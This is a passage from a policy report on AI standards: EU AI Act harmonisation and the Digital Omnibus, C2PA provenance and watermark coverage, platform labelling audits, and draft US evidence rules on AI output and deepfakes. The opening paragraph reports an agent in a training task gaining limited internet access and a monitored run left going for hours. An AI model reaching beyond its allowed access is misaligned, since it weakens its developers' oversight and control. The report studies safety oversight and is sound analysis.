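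An incident in September was an early test of this approach. An agent in a training task got limited internet access, and the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes. A person began looking into it three minutes later, but the task ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

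OpenAI still makes most of these decisions internally. An advisory group of its staff can examine them, and a board committee oversees the process. Some outside scrutiny began on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside.

Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require something similar. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".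 Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the White House may still resist. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

None of these measures would set how accurate a hospital's scan reader has to be. They may also be less universal than they look. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both explain that a safety case is about a particular context, even for the most advanced models. The context of a training run is the developer's own computers, with a known list of things the model must not reach. Only a few companies are involved, and each has full control over the setting.

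Supporters of narrow standards could therefore write a standard for frontier training, treating it as another demanding use alongside courts and medicine. This would cover the July incident without a general rule for AI. But it would stretch the word "use" to include building a model that might never be used, and it would not cover the same danger at a developer whose models were too weak to count as frontier when the standard was written.

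## General rules with sector additions: the European Union's approach

Standards bodies can also combine the two strategies in layers. General standards supply methods and vocabulary for all AI systems, and a profile for each sector adds suitable metrics and thresholds. The European Union is trying this on a large scale through its AI Act. In 2026 it had to decide which layer should govern factory machines and medical devices.

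### What belongs in each layer

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, share the system safety engineers' premise that risk depends on the whole system around a model. A general standard can still require the maker to manage risks, document data, test robustness and keep logs, but the pass marks have to come from the sector.

They propose that general standards contain "hooks" where a sector profile can insert its own targets. A general robustness standard would define tests of how a system copes with unfamiliar data, how it fails under stress, and whether it is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A profile for clinical decision support would use these tests and, for a triage tool, set a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the tool flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears)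 at stated rates of disease. It would also require the tool to be calibrated for each of several demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different thresholds, and the same laboratories could run them.

A diagnostic tool's positive results are less reliable where the disease is rare. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. In an emergency department where 20 percent of patients have the disease, about 69 percent of the patients it flags are ill. In a screening programme where 1 percent have it, only about 8 percent are. The same software could need different thresholds in each setting, so one profile for all clinical decision support is probably too broad. The sector layer could end up with nearly as many documents as a narrow-first strategy would produce, though their writers would not have to invent the tests each time.

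That saving could be large. AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, which makes it hard for one laboratory to confirm another's results. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories check whether measured properties stay within stated limits rather than expect identical outputs. Railways and hospitals both need a method for doing this, and there is little reason to develop one separately for each sector.

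The paper is a proposal with a hypothetical clinical profile. It also identifies a weakness in the layered approach. When a sector regulator and a digital regulator share responsibility for a product, each may assume the other is checking a particular control.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act covers all sectors, but its most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its intended use or because of the product it is part of.

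Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include education, employment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and systems intended to influence how people vote. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that assessment and register the system in a public database. A 2026 amendment reduced the information that providers must register. EDRi, a digital-rights group, expects this to make such systems harder to track (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

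Annex I lists existing product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that one of these laws requires an outside body to assess. For products covered by Section A of the annex, such as medical devices and toys, makers must meet both the Act's duties and the sector's own law. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act's requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the sector's law.

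The Act's duties are much the same for every high-risk system. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for labelling generated content. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, assume that 10 to 20 percent of European AI companies make high-risk systems, but the estimates they cite range from 5 to 33 percent.

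The Act is therefore general in what it requires and specific about where, and it leaves the detail to standards.

### Harmonised standards and why they are late

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text and an annex that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. Independent consultants check these matches, and national standards bodies then comment and normally vote.

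The last step gives a standard legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Makers that follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat them as complying with the requirements it covers unless someone proves otherwise. Makers can use other methods, but must then show that those methods are adequate.

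The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A timeline published by the Council of the EU shows the deadline moving to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start, and delivery projected for the second half of that year. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure". Under it, standards that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version.

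The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, which is how a provider organises and documents the development and maintenance of its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector and as one of the first parts of a larger set that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The document also calls the standard harmonised, but publication alone does not give providers a presumption of conformity. A quality management standard fits easily in the general layer because a hospital supplier and a recruitment company can organise their work in similar ways, but it does not set how accurate either company's product has to be.

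In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith attributes the delay partly to the size of the committee, with its hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and to disputes over its working methods. Smith adds elsewhere that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Kilian and colleagues point to the competing needs of different industries and to standards that depend on one another. For example, good data can make a system more accurate, but optimising for accuracy can entrench bias.

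A committee writing for a single use would also have lacked established methods. But it would have been smaller and would not have had to reconcile the needs of so many industries, so this part of the delay came from trying to cover everything at once.

The original deadline of 23 months was also unrealistic, since Kilian and colleagues give a median of 28.5 months for European standards. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286, the first of many standards, to 12 July 2026. That was nearly 38 months after the request, about nine months longer than the median.

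Delays in the general layer can also delay the sector layer. A 2026 amendment directs the Commission to request standards that would help makers comply with both the AI Act and their sector's law, and its preamble says these should build on general standards already cited in the Official Journal. Some sector documents appeared before the AI Act's first general standard, though they were not written for the Act. Kilian and colleagues mention a British framework from 2023 for validating AI in healthcare and an international specification from 2024 for AI in road vehicles.

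### One law moves machinery and leaves medical devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products in Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

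Industry groups also challenged the layered approach during the Omnibus negotiations by seeking to move every product from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament backed them in March 2026, but the final law moved only machinery. *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, counts this outcome among the most contentious points in the negotiations.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety light barriers around its machines. The company developed an AI camera that could distinguish people from other objects, but abandoned it after seeing what the AI Act would require, including evidence about bias, security testing and monitoring after sale. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, presents this as innovation lost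 to paperwork. But a camera that mistakes a crouching worker for an animal could leave a machine running, so it seems reasonable to require evidence that it recognises all kinds of people.

After the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to such a camera. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, secondary laws that Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on system design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

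Machinery is no longer covered by the AI Act, at least for most purposes, but its makers can still use the Act's harmonised standards. Until standards bodies produce AI standards for machinery, a maker who follows the Act's standards gets a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The maker of an AI scan reader goes through the usual assessment for medical devices, which will also have to cover the AI Act's requirements. The maker can combine the documentation and quality management systems that the two laws require.

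The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit overlapping duties for products that remain in Section A. It can do so only where the sector's law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty being limited, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027, specifying the systems and duties concerned. For example, if medical-device law had equivalent rules on risk management but weaker ones on training data, the Commission could limit the risk-management duty and keep the one on training data.

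This deals with duplication more precisely than moving a whole sector, because someone must compare the two laws duty by duty. It is also slower and depends on the Commission's judgement of what counts as equivalent.

No principle easily explains why machinery moved and medical devices did not. Medical-device law already requires clinical evaluation, risk management and monitoring after sale. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving medical devices, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a defence of the industry's plan. The outcome probably reflects the negotiations more than how well prepared each sector was to handle AI.

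### What overlapping rules cost

DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of the overlapping rules at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million manufacturers. It says a company with 50 employees would pay nearly €600,000 at first and another €150,000 each year. These are lobbying figures, and they are hard to reconcile. The total averages about €14,000 per manufacturer, and it would cover the larger sums for only about 1 percent of the manufacturers.

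The figure of €600,000 has a doubtful origin. A footnote in Bonefeld-Dahl's article supports it with three amounts: €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, and the article credits them to the study by Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations. But in the study the amounts come from different companies. A medical technology company estimated the cost of certification, while legal technology companies gave the highest annual figure. Adding them together may count staff twice, and it does not describe any company in the study. Kilian and colleagues summarise the cost as €100,000 to €300,000 a year. (They are not disinterested either, since Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI.)

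When negotiators reached their deal in May, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) said that regulating machinery under its own law instead of the Act would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. It cited the same study, but that study's figures cover compliance with the whole Act. Machinery makers will still have to meet equivalent requirements under their own law, so they can save only the costs that were actually duplicated.

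The complaint about duplication is better supported than the figures. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that draws on interviews, found that companies struggled most with overlaps between EU laws, including those on medical devices and machinery. DIGITALEUROPE gives two examples. A maker that updates a scan reader has to decide whether the update is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and a "significant change" under medical-device law, and the answers may differ. The Act also requires makers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while medical-device law accepts some risks in return for clinical benefit. This second conflict may be smaller than it sounds, because the Act also allows for an acceptable residual risk. Still, general standards are supposed to provide a common vocabulary, which medicine already had.

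DIGITALEUROPE also says that makers of Section A products must run two separate assessments of the same product, but later in the same document it acknowledges that the AI Act's requirements form part of the sector's own assessment. The more serious obstacle is a shortage of notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments authorise to assess products. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek authorisation under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets existing bodies assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months, and provides for a single application where the sector's law allows one. Regulators can therefore relieve the shortage without moving the products to another section.

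The argument about overlap may also overstate the burden in medicine. Kilian and colleagues found that larger healthcare organisations were using their experience with medical-device rules to prepare for the AI Act, while education companies had no such experience. But even experienced healthcare companies had trouble with products that combined image analysis with a language model.

### What a carve-out can leave uncovered

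In BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), consumer groups argue that the laws in Section A mostly do not address AI-specific risks, so there is little duplication to remove. They say that writing AI requirements into about twelve separate laws would create a patchwork. They also point out that the EU's new toy safety rules rely on the AI Act to deal with AI in toys. Taking toys out of the Act would have weakened those rules as well.

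TÜV AI.Lab, from the certification industry, found that 11 of 12 sector laws have no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replies that this describes the laws before any amendments. That reply is fair for machinery, because the Commission now has a legal duty to add the requirements. Both sides have money at stake, since certifiers earn fees from the assessments that manufacturers would like to avoid.

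Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" for machinery, but the Act's duties for medical devices start on the same day. Makers of medical scan readers will have to meet the AI requirements on 2 August 2028 even if the Commission does nothing more, while makers of factory robots will have to meet them only if the Commission's delegated acts are in place. Ordinary machinery law will apply to the robots in the meantime.

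There may also be a gap in the rules for factories that use AI systems. The requirements that the Commission has to transfer are mainly for makers. They do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to have competent people oversee them, among other things. Employers have duties under workplace safety laws, but those duties may not be the same.

Machinery and medical devices could eventually be useful to compare, since similar requirements will apply to them through different routes. There will be no accident records or assessment results to compare until after August 2028.

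### Three factual questions

Supporters of the three positions disagree partly about facts that the European rules cannot yet supply.

Supporters of narrow and universal standards disagree about whether a standard works when it covers only part of the field. A hospital can benefit from a well-tested scan reader even if other hospitals buy worse ones, but labels on generated images may be of little use if most images don't carry them. Little is lost by starting with one use if partial coverage usually works, but the case for covering everything from the start is stronger if it usually fails.

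A second disagreement is about whether standards made for one use have spread to others. If they rarely have, someone has to write general standards deliberately, even if that takes as long as it has taken JTC 21.

It is also unclear whether a safety argument made for one use holds in another. The layered position assumes that methods carry over but thresholds do not. Sector profiles can be short if more of the argument carries over than this, but if less does, general standards will supply little beyond vocabulary and each sector will have to write most of its own standards.

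## Whether provenance and labels work when coverage is partial

Marks on pictures, sound and text are a good test of whether a standard works when its coverage is partial. Lawmakers in Europe, China and California want every AI-generated item to carry a mark, and auditors have measured how often labels appear. A valid signature on a genuine photograph is useful even if hardly anyone else signs, but a missing signature means very little until nearly every genuine picture has one.

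### From the camera to the viewer

When a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the C2PA system, software in the camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds, two of which every record must contain. One gives the actions performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, holds a hash of the file, a short string computed from its contents. If anyone changes the contents, software will compute a different hash.

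The camera then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. The certificate that identifies the signer must come from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Websites prove their identity to browsers with the same kind of certificate. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which usually travels inside the picture file. If the camera is online, it can also get a time-stamp from a trusted service. This matters to archives because a manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. If the camera was offline, someone can add the time-stamp later, while the certificate is still valid.

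When the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest with a new hash and lists the original as an "ingredient". An image generator writes a manifest recording that a model made the image. In 2026, C2PA published guidance on a new field for the model used and the degree of human oversight, and on marking which part of an image AI changed.

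Young and colleagues describe three checks made by software at the viewer's end. The software looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a trust list, and recomputes the hash to compare it with the one in the manifest. The assertions in the manifest may still be false even if all three checks succeed.

### Where marks get lost

A screenshot is a new file with no manifest. Re-encoding a file, for instance to compress a photo, changes its contents, so the old hash no longer matches even if the manifest survives. Some social media platforms also strip metadata from every upload. A platform that resizes pictures could instead check the manifest, then sign the new version itself. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore something like this.

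A watermark can survive some of this treatment because it is part of the content. A model watermarks text by slightly favouring some words over others, and the text must be long enough for this pattern to be detected. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of Europe's labelling code and the major providers settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

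Finding a stored copy of an image's manifest through its watermark doesn't verify the image. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, its watermark and its fingerprint (a looser kind of hash that still matches after small edits). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the file still had a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. The second route can verify a picture after a platform has removed its manifest, but not a screenshot, because the screenshot's contents no longer match the hash.

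Accurate marks can mislead people too. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The editor correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a platform displays only a general AI label, viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Showing them the original and the small region that changed would largely defeat the attack, but only on platforms that keep those details.

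### What a missing mark is worth

Let $f$ be the share of items that are fake and $c$ the share of genuine items that reach the viewer with a valid signature. Suppose also that no fake has a valid signature. The unsigned items then consist of all the fakes and the genuine items without signatures, so the chance that an unsigned item is fake is

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-c)}$$

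If 100 of 10,000 pictures are unsigned fakes and half of the 9,900 genuine pictures are signed, 4,950 genuine pictures are unsigned, and fakes make up about 2 percent of all unsigned pictures. If 90 percent of genuine pictures are signed, 990 are unsigned and the fakes' share is about 9 percent. The share reaches 50 percent only when 99 percent of genuine pictures are signed. The last column of this table shows the share when fakes are much more common.

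| Genuine items with a signature | Chance an unsigned item is fake, if 1% of all items are fake | The same, if 20% of all items are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 71% |
| 99% | 50% | 96% |

At coverage $c$, a missing signature multiplies the odds that an item is fake by $1/(1-c)$. That is a factor of 2 at 50 percent coverage, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so most of the benefit comes as coverage approaches 100 percent. If 1 percent of pictures are fake, a viewer would need coverage of about 99.95 percent to be 95 percent sure that an unsigned picture is fake.

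Coverage here counts only signatures that are still attached when a picture reaches the viewer. If every camera in the world signed its pictures but apps stripped the signatures from half of them, $c$ would be only 50 percent.

The formula also assumes that all genuine pictures are equally likely to be signed, which is unrealistic. For example, 99 percent of genuine pictures might be signed overall, but only 20 percent of those taken by bystanders at protests, many of whom have old phones. If 1 percent of protest pictures are fake, an unsigned one has only about a 1 percent chance of being fake. A viewer who relied on the overall rate would estimate the chance at 50 percent. Young and colleagues worry about this kind of mistake when citizens record human rights abuses without provenance tools.

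The value of a valid signature as evidence depends much less on coverage. If no fakes had valid signatures, a single signed picture would be trustworthy even if nobody else signed. In practice, a forger might get a valid signature on a fake by photographing a screen or stealing a signing key. If a share $c$ of genuine pictures and a share $s$ of fakes have valid signatures, a signature multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by $c/s$. With 5 percent of genuine pictures and one in a thousand fakes signed, that factor is 50. Early adopters can therefore gain more by making signatures hard to forge than by recruiting more signers.

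### Closed groups and the open internet

A police force can get close to complete coverage by issuing all its officers cameras that sign their footage, and a single publisher can do so by signing all its own output. In October 2026 the British government said in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it was trialling signatures on some of its content. A valid signature can already show that an item came from the government, whatever other publishers do. If the government signed everything it published, an unsigned video of a ministerial announcement would also be suspicious, but while it signs only some of its output, a missing signature proves little.

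The open internet may never reach this point. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo at capture, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from an advertising company, but Young and colleagues expect most files to have no recoverable provenance until C2PA is more widespread. Some people also have good reasons not to sign. Masnick's Techdirt article retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. She gave her name and email address when she installed her editing software, which supports C2PA. Some of the most important genuine footage will come from people like her, who would be safer without a signature.

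### Three attempts at universal coverage

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes, along with some text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to complying with both duties. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. The duty to label deepfakes had no such delay, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

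The code calls for providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is enough (Slaughter and May, *Transparency of AI-generated content*). IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it. Signatories must also leave existing marks in files that users upload, and must give the public a free way to detect the signatories' own marks. Someone who finds a suspicious image now has to try each company's detector in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. The Act calls for marking that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC says no existing method is all four.

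The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed still have to obey the law in the EU, but they have not committed to the code's methods.

The Act has already increased coverage of text beyond what years of voluntary promises achieved. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found that Google was watermarking its models' text but found no sign that Anthropic was. OpenAI had developed a method but held it back, partly because tampering could defeat it and partly because it might stigmatise non-native English speakers. Uuk reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act, and that other major providers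 were making similar changes.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, later amended by AB 853) also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). They must put a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The threshold spares small companies, but forgers can still use small generators that the law doesn't cover.

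AB 853 extends the law beyond the companies that run generators. Besides the duties on large platforms and camera makers, from January 2027 it bars sites that host generative systems from knowingly offering any that do not mark their output. This should make unmarked open models harder to find, though it won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Two of these requirements could make marks less reliable as they become more common. Young and colleagues warn that the provenance data California's platforms must detect could include ordinary camera metadata. Anyone can edit that metadata, so viewers could see false dates and places alongside secure records. Public detectors also help attackers, who can keep testing altered copies to learn how a watermark works. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks, before a company opens its detector to everyone,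 but a company cannot keep its detector private if the law requires a public one.

China started earlier, with rules on "deep synthesis" that require providers to label generated content that might mislead the public and forbid people to remove the labels. Its 2025 labelling measures require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and make platforms check for them. There is little public evidence of how well this works. According to Billo's guide, China's internet regulator took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026.

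### What happened when auditors posted AI content

The best evidence about platforms comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all owned by companies that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

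A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement in March 2026. The auditor made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, the only platform that had not improved since the first audit, labelled 15 of 105. Results varied by generator, platform and even the device used for the upload.

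The averages hide some complete successes. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's tools. Meta's generator, by contrast, did not seem to attach Content Credentials at all, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. So the technology can work well when the companies at both ends use it. (TikTok joined the same committee in July 2026, as The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports, but Meta's record suggests waiting for another audit before expecting much from that.)

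A label appears only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives the upload and the platform displays what it finds. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, viewers would see labels on only about 73 percent of generated items. A platform can also find a mark and choose not to display it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

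In August 2026, shortly after the European and Californian duties began, Indicator looked for the public detectors that the new rules require from thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law. It found detectors for only six companies and fooled all but one of them (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*).

All three tests come from one publication and took place before 2 December, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to older systems. California's duties on platforms have not started yet. The tests are therefore better evidence of what companies did when labelling was mostly voluntary than of what the laws will achieve. Repeating the March audit in 2027 would be a fairer test of the laws.

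### Careless misuse

Supporters of wide labelling can accept these results and reply that most people who share synthetic pictures are not determined forgers. Someone who reposts an AI picture of a flood because it looks dramatic will not bother to remove a watermark. If the platform adds a label automatically, viewers get a warning they would otherwise have missed. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* says that TikTok has already labelled more than three billion videos.

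Indicator's platform audits are a reasonable test of this reply because the auditor used mainstream tools from companies that support labelling. The platforms still missed about two thirds of the content in the first audit, and the best of them missed a third in the second. Labels do seem to affect people who see them. Billo's guide describes experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew much less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. This shows that people notice and care about labels, but not that labels stop them from believing false things. It also means that honest creators lose some of their audience when they disclose AI use, which gives them a reason to avoid labels too.

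The benefit is likely to vary by type of harm. Young and colleagues considered 14 risks, including harassment, fraud and disinformation. For some, they expected provenance, watermarks and fingerprints each to do little to reduce the harm. A nonconsensual intimate image, for example, can humiliate its subject whether or not it is labeled.

Labels can also make things worse if viewers take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and that 30 of those come from forgers who keep them unmarked. Before any labelling, forgeries make up 3 percent of the feed. If the platform labels two thirds of the other 270 AI-generated pictures, 820 pictures remain unlabelled, and 3.7 percent of them are forgeries. Labelling all 270 would raise that to 4.1 percent. The labels still warn viewers about at least 180 pictures they might have taken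 for real, so the reply is right about careless misuse. But as platforms label more honest content, an unlabelled picture becomes slightly more likely to be a forgery, while viewers probably become more inclined to trust it.

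## Court evidence: two proposed rules and why they stalled

Courts look like a promising place to start writing AI standards, because a false recording can send an innocent person to prison and a single body, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, drafts the rules of evidence for US federal courts. The committee has worked on AI since 2023 and drafted two rules, but neither is in force.

### Unreliable software and fake recordings

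The two drafts deal with different problems. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes evidence that everyone knows came from AI from evidence that may have come from it without anyone saying so. Draft Rule 707 is meant for disputes over the first kind. If a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match, for example, both sides know that software produced it, and they argue about whether the software is reliable. Draft Rule 901(c) is meant for disputes over the second kind. If a man offers a recording of his business partner admitting to fraud and the partner calls it a deepfake, they argue about whether the recording is authentic.

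### Rule 707: AI output without an expert

Federal courts already have a test for expert witnesses under Rule 702, which requires an expert's opinion to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The test also covers any AI that the expert relies on. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule may not cover AI output offered without an expert, for example by a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. If so, a party could avoid the test by offering AI output without calling an expert.

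Under the version of Rule 707 that the committee discussed in May 2026, a judge would first ask whether the output would count as expert testimony if a person had given it. A comparison of two faces would count, but a straight copy of a phone's messages probably would not. A federal defender told the committee that the answer should change if someone uses an AI tool to infer relationships between people from those messages.

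If the rule applies, the party offering the output must show that the output more likely than not meets the four requirements for an expert's opinion. This ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side fair notice. The rule exempts facts that courts accept without proof, and the committee discussed distances on Google Maps as an example.

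Under the draft note accompanying the rule, judges should exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could still get the output admitted by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing studies that show a low error rate, though the note does not define "low".

### Rule 901: today's low bar, and a higher one

To get a recording admitted today, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. A witness who recognises the people in a video is usually sufficient. The judge does not have to believe the witness, because the jury decides whether the video is genuine.

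Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps when someone claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

| Rule | What is in dispute | Who must prove it | Standard of proof |
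|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Whether the item is authentic | The party offering it | A reasonable jury could find that it is |
| Draft 901(c), first step | Whether generative AI fabricated it | The party challenging it | A reasonable person could find that it did |
| Draft 901(c), second step | Whether the item is authentic | The party offering it | More likely than not |
| Draft 707 | Whether the AI output is reliable | The party offering it | More likely than not |

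The committee wants the first step because otherwise a party could force its opponent to defend every video just by saying "deepfake". The second step makes the judge a gatekeeper. Furman, who chairs the committee, gave three reasons for treating deepfakes differently from older forgeries: they are easy to make, they are hard to detect, and jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording they have watched or heard.

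Courts have already disagreed about who must prove whether evidence is authentic. A New York appeals court excluded a video that might have been a deepfake because it was not sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge objected that parties would now have to prove in every case that their evidence is not fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, said that Rule 901(c) would change both results.

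### A disputed voice recording

Suppose an employee sues her company in federal court, claiming it fired her for reporting safety violations. She offers a 40-second phone recording in which her manager appears to admit it. The manager says the conversation never happened and someone cloned his voice.

Under today's rule, the employee testifies that she made the recording and knows the manager's voice. The judge admits the recording, the manager disputes it, and the jury decides whom to believe.

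Under Rule 901(c), the company would have to give reasonable notice before trial that it planned to present evidence of fabrication. A bare claim would not be enough, but the committee did not agree on how much more the company would need. Furman suggested that a sworn denial might be enough. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the denial sufficient. If a sworn denial is enough, anyone willing to lie under oath can trigger the higher standard, but someone framed by a flawless fake may have nothing else to offer. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable.

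Capra responded by proposing to add eight possible signs of fabrication to the draft note, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the item itself; the others concern its circumstances. In this case, the company might show that the file's metadata dates from two weeks after the alleged conversation, that the employee can produce only a compressed copy, and that she had paid for a voice-cloning service.

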